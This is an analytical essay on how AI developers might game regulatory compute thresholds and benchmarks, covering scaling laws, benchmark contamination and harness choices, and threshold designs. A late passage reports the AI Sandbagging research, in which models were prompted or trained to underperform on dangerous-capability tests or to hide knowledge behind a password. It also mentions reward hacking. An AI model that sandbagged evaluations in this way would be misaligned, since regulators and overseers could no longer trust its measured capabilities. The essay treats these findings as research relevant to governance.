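Companies don't seem to have adopted computation at the time of use to avoid the thresholds. The techniques are older than the laws. AlphaGo Zero searched ahead through possible moves in 2017, and in 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote large numbers of programs and filtered them. OpenAI still released GPT-4.5, which was trained with more than 10^26 operations, five months after it announced o1. DeepSeek built R1 in China, where no compute threshold was in force.

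Developers had a more pressing reason to look for another method. In late 2024 several of them were reportedly disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of text in the world, of which leading models were already trained on around 15 trillion. Inference is also easier to pay for. A company has to finance a training run before it earns anything from the model, but it can charge customers for inference as they use it. OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most inference compute.

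For ordinary questions, companies have a commercial reason to favor training compute over inference compute. Ord calculates that when a company uses most of its computation to answer customers, ten times as much pretraining roughly triples its total bill, because a larger model costs more per token. Ten times as much inference per answer raises the bill nearly tenfold. Companies with many customers therefore train small models on far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a developer can cut the cost of each token to about a fifth this way by using about 16 times as much training compute.

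A developer that wanted to stay under a threshold could reverse that trade by training a larger model on less text. It would reach the same ability with less training computation but pay more for each answer. Ruiloba Portilla found the opposite trend. Measured against the Chinchilla ratio, models have been shrinking by about 42 percent a year while their training data has grown. His data cover only models whose size and training data are known or estimated, so they could miss a closed model near a threshold. But a company that went against this trend only for models just under 10^26 operations would be spending extra on every answer, most likely because of the law.

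## What happens when compute and benchmark scores become commercial targets?

AI companies competed over model size before any law addressed it. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published the first well-known scaling laws for language models. They recommended using most of any extra compute for a bigger model and only a little for more training text. By their figures, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on about 1.9 times as much text.

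Companies followed the advice to build larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The next year DeepMind built Gopher with 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia built Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion and promoted it as the largest model of its kind. Both were trained on about as much text as GPT-3.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6 × P × D) |
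|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |

In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 smaller models and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. It tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60 percent for Gopher. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on most tests, with about two-thirds of the compute.

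The race also had a technical cause. The 2020 advice was partly a mistake, which DeepMind traced to how OpenAI had set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) for runs of different lengths. But parameter counts were also easier to advertise than the amount of training text. Companies ended up with models that were trained on too little text for their size and cost several times more to run than necessary.

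Parameter counts then became a very poor guide to ability. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters easily beat Falcon 180B, an open model with 180 billion. But the difference in parameters exaggerates how far compute had failed as a guide. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters, but by the formula it used only about five times the compute, because Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion.

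### What a GPT number stands for

OpenAI's model names were another rough measure of size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training compute had risen about a hundredfold with each whole-number step in the GPT series. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue the pattern. Instead, it probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

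Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. Developers used to spend about a hundred times as much on pretraining as on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. From about September 2024, the methods behind reasoning models made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that they let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

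OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too many experiments and too much time, while Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. Lower running costs may also have mattered, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much.

The estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI has no official totals and warns that the tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. Its comparison covers only each model's final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute behind GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, even if the final run used less.

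Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 was an attempt at GPT-5. If so, OpenAI kept the GPT-5 name for a model that performed well enough. Customers could then go on expecting a big improvement with each new number, but they could no longer infer anything about compute from it.

GPT-4.5 doesn't show that scaling had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, which left little time for training recipes to improve. GPT-4.5, with about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, landed on or above that trend. This is one person's extrapolation from another company's models, but it suggests that a model can perform as well as scaling predicts and still disappoint its developer. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding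 than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and it seems to have been right. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its vice president for research called the model the company's largest training project, with more than 100,000 chips used for pretraining, according to 第一财经's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), a Chinese business news report. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says training took 90 to 120 days and cost $500 million to $1 billion, but names no source for either figure.

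If those figures are right, 100,000 chips as fast as the H100, at 50 percent utilisation, would have performed about 3.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Newer chips might have performed two or three times as many. If training compute had grown a hundredfold with each whole version number since GPT-4, the run would have required about 10^29 operations, at least a hundred times more than either estimate. That run would have cost around $70 billion at Heim and Koessler's price.

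### Why companies advertise some figures and hide others

OpenAI announced a chip count for Astra but, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, has not disclosed the model's size. The chip count alone isn't enough to calculate total training compute.

Companies seem to publish the figures that impress investors, customers and recruits without helping rivals. A data centre's size shows that a company can afford the next model. Mark Zuckerberg posted an image of Meta's planned Hyperion data centre laid over Manhattan. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2026) writes in *AI's Scale* that he first assumed a critic had made it. OpenAI says it reached its goal of 10 gigawatts of US computing capacity years early, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. It had contracted three of those gigawatts in the previous 90 days, so the figure appears to include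 data centres that it can't use yet.

Disclosing a model's size, training data and total compute would help competitors copy it. OpenAI withheld all of these when it released GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. Companies also have a reason to withhold compute totals near a legal threshold, since a published figure could be used against them.

Low compute can also be a selling point if the model is good. DeepSeek drew wide attention for its $5.6 million training cost figure, and Anthropic credited better algorithms when it disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26 operations. Developers publicize small runs that turned out well, which makes small runs look better than they usually are. They can also choose never to announce large runs that turned out badly, which does the same for large runs. These biases push the slope of a curve fitted to capability against compute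 in opposite directions, and outsiders can't tell which is bigger.

### When the test becomes the target

Benchmark scores are an even more direct selling point than compute. A company that wants a high score can build a more capable model, but it can also train the model on problems like those in the test, choose a favourable test set-up, or report only the tests that went well. Scores can also rise unintentionally when test answers end up in the training data.

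SWE-bench Verified had been the standard coding test since August 2024. It contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a bug, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI wondered whether the models were responsible for the remaining failures.

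OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

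That comes to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved fairly, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84 percent. The best models were already scoring three points below that.

The models had seen some of the problems or fixes in training, because both are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, and all three could recall the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the description and the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about 6 points to its score. The tests for one of them required an option that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from a later version of the software.

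OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, after the best score on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review found 27.4 percent of the tasks broken and human engineers found 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

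Some faults in SWE-bench Pro raise scores. The reviewers found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. This was the most common fault in 9.4 percent of the tasks. If the other broken tasks were impossible and models passed all the rest, the top score would be about 75 percent. The actual top score was five points higher, so models must have passed some tasks whose tests were unfair. They might have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code or remembered them, although OpenAI found fewer signs of memorised answers than in the older benchmark.

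OpenAI sells models that people judge by these tests, so it isn't a neutral auditor. But its evidence counts against its own scores, and it published examples that others can check. Neither audit shows that a company deliberately trained on the answers.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A test's set-up can matter as much as its questions. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published scores on earlier versions of the test in 2025, so a good result has commercial value.

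A model plays the games through a harness, software that shows it each screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model keeps only the notes it decides to write. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use its developer's own memory features, which for Astra preserve its private reasoning between moves and summarise long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost under each harness.

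| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 percent, $26,098 | 98.6 percent, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8 percent, $40,705 | 99.9 percent, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5 percent, $38,166 | 98.0 percent, $21,298 |
| None | 35.2 percent, $49,791 | 96.7 percent, $23,457 |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort at all, Astra scored 34 points more than it did with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

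OpenAI had argued for such a change in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to keep working out each game afresh. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

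This is a reasonable complaint, since customers use the models with these features switched on. ARC Prize also has a good reason for its Standard harness, which lets people compare companies under equal conditions. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes a misleading comparison because it lists Astra's 99.9 percent beside Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. A footnote discloses the difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison spread widely and acknowledges that TNW repeated it. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

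Broader measures moved much less. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 and Sol 162 on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9 on another composite index. Companies will naturally feature the tests with the largest jumps in a launch announcement.

### How inflated scores bend the curve

Suppose researchers want to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, using the invented scale from earlier. Models trained with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations have true scores of 35, 50 and 65, a gain of 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The researchers' estimate depends on which models have inflated scores.

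| Distortion | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | Apparent gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Every model gains 6 points | 41 | 56 | 71 | 15 |
| Larger models gain more (0, 3 and 9 points) | 35 | 53 | 74 | 19.5 |
| Smaller models gain more (9, 3 and 0 points) | 44 | 53 | 65 | 10.5 |
| Faulty tests cap scores at 60 | 35 | 50 | 60 | 12.5 |

If leaked answers raise the scores of all newer models equally, the curve of score against compute shifts up but keeps its slope. If older models had no such help, researchers will think that training recipes have improved. On this scale, 6 extra points look like 2.5 times as much effective compute.

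If benchmark scores are inflated more for larger models, compute looks more valuable than it is. This is plausible where test answers have leaked into training data, because larger models memorise more rare details from that data, as Hooker notes. Inflated scores for small models make compute look less valuable. A developer that wants to advertise a cheap model has an incentive to tune it to well-known tests, and compute and capability will then appear to decouple as small models seem to catch up with large ones.

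Scores level off at the top when tests are faulty or too easy. OpenAI's security tests may be an example. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and Sol scored 78.5 percent. OpenAI worried that its models had seen old flaws in training, so it built a version from flaws of the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39 percent and Sol 5.5 percent. The gap between the models grew from 21.5 to 33.5 points, although the new flaws may also have been harder.

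Changing the test set-up partway through distorts the trend in scores. An analyst who compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent would attribute the whole 92-point gain to the newer model and its larger training run, when 37 of those points came from the harness.

These errors don't predictably cancel out. Even within SWE-bench Verified, memorized fixes raise scores while unfair tests lower them. When analysts infer a closed model's compute from its scores, inflated scores also raise the compute estimate, so the model still seems to fit the old curve.

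### When planning keeps a regularity alive

Some regularities last because people plan around them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. Chips kept roughly to that pace for several decades, although no physical law required it.

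The chip industry coordinated around the prediction. A chip maker can't produce a new generation of chips unless other companies have the right lithography machines, chemicals and testing equipment ready at the same time. From the early 1990s the American industry published a roadmap of what each generation would need and when. The roadmap became international later that decade and continued until 2016. Suppliers that worked to its dates made the prediction come true, and a company that fell behind expected its rivals to be on time.

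But the roadmap didn't preserve all the benefits of smaller transistors. Around 2005 chips stopped getting much faster with each generation, because smaller transistors no longer used proportionally less power, and manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead. The doubling also came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020.

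MacKenzie described a similar process in financial markets in his 2006 book *An Engine, Not a Camera*. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the price of an option, a contract giving the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Market prices at first differed from the formula's. Traders then used the formula to find options that looked too cheap or too expensive, and their buying and selling moved prices closer to those the formula gave. MacKenzie calls a model performative when its use changes the market it describes.

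Using a model can also make it less accurate. Before the crash of October 1987, many large investors followed a strategy, based on the same theory, of selling as prices fell. MacKenzie thinks their selling probably made the crash worse. Option prices have departed from the simple formula ever since.

### Does investment in scaling work this way?

Belief in scale encourages spending on it. In *AI's Scale*, MacKenzie quotes Sam Altman recalling that OpenAI's founders had a "religious" level of belief that AI would keep improving with scale. According to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested this year that the company with the most compute will win if rivals' models keep improving at a similar pace. OpenAI has raised $122 billion this year, much of it for infrastructure. Morgan Stanley estimates that the world will spend $2.9 trillion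 on data centres between 2025 and 2028.

So investment can sustain the growth of training compute, much as the roadmap sustained the growth in transistors. AI's closest equivalent may be Nvidia's forecast. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next model to need 400,000 chips, which Infobae calculates would use about 1.2 gigawatts of power. Suppliers can use such a forecast to prepare, and Nvidia earns more if they do.

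Buying more operations doesn't make each one more useful. Buying chips doesn't move a model's loss towards anyone's forecast, whereas traders who bought an underpriced option moved its price towards the one the formula gave. Altman wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. MacKenzie points out that each equal improvement therefore costs ten times as much as the last. At Heim and Koessler's price, runs of 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28 operations would cost $70 million, $700 million and $7 billion, unless chips became cheaper.

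Belief in scaling can still improve the return on compute indirectly, by influencing what people work on. Hooker observes that companies find a larger training run less risky to propose than an untested method, and easier to fit into quarterly plans. Researchers therefore work hard to make large runs worthwhile and look for other stages of training where extra compute is useful. The reasoning methods of 2024 opened up one such stage, much as chip makers turned to multiple processors when processor speeds stalled.

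The results so far suggest that this effect is limited. If investment in compute determined its own return, the largest training runs should have produced the best models. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest runs was growing fivefold a year, which would be about 56-fold over two and a half years. Yet most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, and some larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, weren't clearly better than their rivals.

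More good data is also hard to buy. Lonneke van der Plas, who studies language technology, told MacKenzie that much of the Maltese text online is poor machine translation, so a model trained on all of it does worse than one trained on a careful selection.

AI companies also lack some of what made the chip roadmap work. Chip makers and suppliers agreed on common technical targets, whereas AI developers keep their training recipes secret from one another. Investment also depends on results. Epoch AI expects investors to increase spending about tenfold at a time and check the returns each time. Each tenfold increase also adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it, because companies have to build larger data centres, then power plants and chip factories. If the mid-2025 trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but these delays would push it back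 to about 2035.

Investors may also react too late. MacKenzie writes that diminishing returns ought to let an AI bubble deflate slowly, as each new model disappoints a little more, but that fear of missing out usually keeps a bubble growing until a small event bursts it. DeepSeek's cheap model nearly caused such a crash in early 2025. A crash could halt growth in training compute without changing what a training run of a given size can achieve.

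## Can a threshold be written so that it is hard to game?

People have proposed at least six changes that would make a compute threshold harder to get around. Each blocks some ways of avoiding it but gives developers something new to game. To compare them, we can reuse the invented figures from earlier, in which ten times the compute adds 10 points of capability, each point is worth $20 million to the developer, and the duties above the threshold cost $50 million.

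Suppose a developer wants to train with 1.5 × 10^26 operations when the threshold is 10^26. Stopping at the threshold would lose it 1.8 points, worth $35 million, but save it $50 million in duties, so it stops there.

### A lower line

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) recommends a federal threshold of 10^25 operations. The proposed duties would apply to companies that develop models above that threshold and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research and development budget of more than $1 billion. Politico reported in October that Anthropic had pitched a draft bill to lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

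If the threshold were 10^25, the developer in the example would have to cut its run fifteenfold to stay below it. It would lose almost 12 points, or $235 million, so it would train the model it wanted and accept the duties. Companies planning runs between 1.0 and 1.8 × 10^25 would be the ones tempted to shrink them. Flagship models are well above that range, but a company's cheaper models may not be, and a student distilled from a much larger teacher can easily finish below 10^25. Anthropic's framework reduces the benefit of keeping one model small, because a developer that met the criteria would have to publish a risk report at least every six months on all the models it offers to outsiders.

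The EU already uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, which may still be too high to cover some important models, such as DeepSeek-V3. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, although a US government testing centre had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training) than similar American models.

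David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the proposed threshold is much too low. He wrote on X that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 that leading models use, and that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

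If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a 100-fold gap equals a little over three years of growth. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, which many start-ups can afford. So Sacks is right about the compute test taken alone. But under the framework, a start-up with little revenue and a research budget of $50 million would have no obligations, however much compute it used.

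Sacks has a stronger case with the word "eventually," because the $500 million limit would rise only with inflation. A company with $70 million in AI revenue that doubled every year would pass it within three years. The framework also doesn't explain whether a software company that fine-tunes another company's large open model has "developed" a model above the line. If it has, the rule would reach many firms that never trained a large model. The bill is still private, so Sacks may be objecting to wording that differs from the framework's. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes the revenue and spending tests to the June framework, not to the bill, though an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals.

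Both sides have money at stake. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm, Craft Ventures, invests in technology start-ups. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026), so a fixed compliance cost burdens it less than a smaller rival. The bill would also override some state laws, while California is considering giving itself the power to order shutdowns. Baker Botts explains that under the bill only the Commerce Department could try to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

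The lower threshold could also add more to Anthropic's duties than to those of some rivals. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, and a threshold of 10^25 would presumably cover many of them. Rivals whose main models already exceed 10^26 would be less affected. But the extra burden on Anthropic seems small, because the main new duty for each model would be a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, which Anthropic already publishes. Its stake in the bill depends more on which state laws the bill replaces.

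### A cost trigger beside the compute trigger

The developer in the example could stop at 10^26 and spend the money it saved on better data or more research. Casper and colleagues favour separate triggers for cost and for compute. If crossing either one brings a model under the law, a developer that wants to stay outside it has to limit its total spending too, so it can't use the savings from compute to make up for the lost capability.

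A law is easier to escape if it joins the two triggers with "and" rather than "or". The version of SB 1047 that California's legislature passed in 2024 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, so a developer could escape by staying under either figure. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same sum would buy 2.9 × 10^26 two years later. The cost test would therefore have exempted larger and larger runs, even if no developer tried to avoid the law.

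A threshold based on cost gives developers a reason to adjust prices. The quoted cost of DeepSeek-V3 roughly halves under a lower assumed rental price for chips. Google trains on chips it designs itself, so someone has to set an hourly price for them. A cloud company could sell computing cheaply to a developer it has invested in. Tax authorities have struggled with this kind of pricing between related companies for decades.

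No American state has tested a cost trigger in practice, because SB 1047 never became law and New York dropped the cost trigger from its RAISE Act before the act took effect.

### Tests on the company

If a law based its duties on the company alone, the developer in the example would have the same duties whatever the size of its training run, so it would use the 1.5 × 10^26 operations it had planned. Company tests are very attractive because a developer's decisions about compute do not change its legal duties, and so the law would not disturb the existing relation between compute and capability. The American state laws get only part of this benefit because they combine a revenue test with a compute threshold.

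Revenue is hard for the leading developers to manipulate. A company just over a $500 million limit might push a contract into January to stay below it for one more year, but a company that earns ten times as much can't do that. Corporate structure is easier to change. A House discussion draft from June sets two tiers, at $50 million and $500 million of gross revenue in the previous calendar year, and counts affiliates' revenue, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Counting affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding the threshold by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary, but it wouldn't stop a rich backer from paying an independent laboratory to do the work.

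Revenue tests also miss companies that have a lot of money but nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would cover such a company once it spent that much, but it would also give companies a reason to classify some of their research spending as something else.

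Anthropic's revenue test counts only revenue from AI, whereas California's counts all revenue. Meta, for example, uses AI to choose which advertisements people see, and it isn't obvious how much of its advertising revenue comes from AI. Under Anthropic's test, a company near the limit would have plenty of room to decide how much of its revenue to count.

### Judgement by officials

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market.

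Suppose American officials had a similar power, and the developer in the example thought there was an even chance that they would designate its model anyway. Stopping at the line would save it $25 million on average but cost it $35 million, so it would go ahead with the larger run. Only developers planning runs of up to 1.3 times the line, instead of 1.8 times, would gain by stopping. Even an uncertain power of designation therefore does a lot to deter small evasions. Officials could also use it to designate a dangerous model far below the line, which a better line wouldn't let them do.

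When providers above the European line notify the Commission, they can argue that their model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, though the Commission may reject the argument. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a new assessment after six months. These options help a developer whose inefficient training took a modest model past 10^25 operations.

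Developers can instead game the evidence that officials see. A developer that wants to avoid designation has a reason to publish few test results, and one contesting the presumption has a reason to present results that make its model look weak. Officials may also treat companies unequally or give in to lobbying. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria every year, with procedural and judicial safeguards to limit its discretion.

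Leaving designation to officials also makes developers' responses harder to predict. Lucas argued that a government can forecast how people will respond to a policy only if those people understand it. A developer that can't tell whether officials will designate its model might respond unexpectedly, such as by keeping the model out of Europe. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so nobody yet knows how firmly it will use them.

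### A line that moves

Critics worry that a fixed compute threshold will cover too many developers or miss powerful models. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that cheaper computing and continued investment could bring a growing number of developers over 10^26. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed threshold will miss new models that are just as powerful but used less compute, while still covering older, inefficient ones.

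To track a fixed level of capability, a compute threshold would have to fall as training methods improved. Tracking the leading models would instead mean raising it as their compute grew. Hooker suggested something like the second approach in 2024, with regulators regularly resetting the threshold by comparing models with others of the same period. The table shows where each rule would put the threshold after three years, starting from 10^26 operations.

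| How the line changes | Line after three years |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Falls by half every 16 months | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Falls by half every 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Falls by half every 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Falls by half every 5 months | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| Rises fourfold a year with the largest runs | 6.4 × 10^27 |

The sixteen-month figure comes from the Reason Foundation and matches a 2020 OpenAI study that measured progress in image recognition. For language models, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If a threshold were lowered at the same rate, the two ends of that range would put it at values 25 times apart after three years, too wide a gap for a legislator to defend a precise number.

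A threshold that falls over time can keep up with gains in training efficiency, provided that regulators can measure those gains. Developers would then have another reason to keep their algorithms secret, because a published improvement would lower the threshold for everyone. Avoidance would also distort the measurement. In the small model, a developer that cut a planned run of 10^26 to just under 10^25 scored 55, while the old curve predicted 50. A regulator who attributed the extra 5 points to better training recipes would think that efficiency had more than doubled and would lower the threshold for every developer, including those that had not tried to avoid it.

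A threshold tied to the largest training runs depends on what other companies do. If it were set at a tenth of the largest run, one company's run of 10^27 operations would put it at 10^26 and exempt most of the Claude models of 2026. Regulators would also have to know the size of the largest run, which companies don't usually disclose. If the threshold were a percentile of all released models, a company could shift it by releasing dozens of tiny ones.

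No jurisdiction has an automatic adjustment of either kind. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and the threshold is still 10^25. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology will report every year on whether the state's thresholds should change, but only the legislature can change them. American officials did change the limits on chip exports several times, and Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay within them.

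### Measuring the model itself

Regulators could avoid these problems with inputs by measuring the results of training. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. These limits would be voluntary rather than legal, but the same question arises of whether developers could game them.

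A developer can get around a compute limit with a better pretraining algorithm, but not a loss limit, because loss already reflects the quality of the pretraining recipe. However, reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company to OpenAI's proposal for an AI "speed limit" and published Anthropic's loss curve. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the figures he compared, including scores on an index that combines many benchmarks.

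| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan cites Goodhart's law and warns that such a limit could push developers further towards reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to aim for high scores. He would combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the companies.

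Loss can also be manipulated. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that one could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still think limiting perplexity would be good, though worse than some alternatives, and they consider loss harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

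A threshold based on tests of dangerous abilities comes closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. Anthropic's framework suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. But Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every new model would crush start-ups and waste effort on thousands of models that obviously pose no risk. Test results also arrive too late to be used to impose duties during training.

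The example shows a more basic weakness of tests, which is that a developer can do badly on one without giving up any capability, whereas the developer that stopped at the compute line gave up $35 million of it. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

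Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that something similar is possible with language models. They prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general tests. They also trained smaller models to hide such knowledge unless the user supplied a password. These experiments don't show that any company has misled a regulator this way. A developer could legally get much of the same benefit by testing its model with only a few simple prompts and no tools.

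Anthropic also warns of "evaluator shopping", where companies look for the least demanding outside tester. It suggests that agencies rate the testers and assign good ones at random in important cases. Its draft bill would still let companies pay their own evaluators if the payment doesn't depend on the result. According to the Governor of California, the state has recently passed two laws on the problem. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

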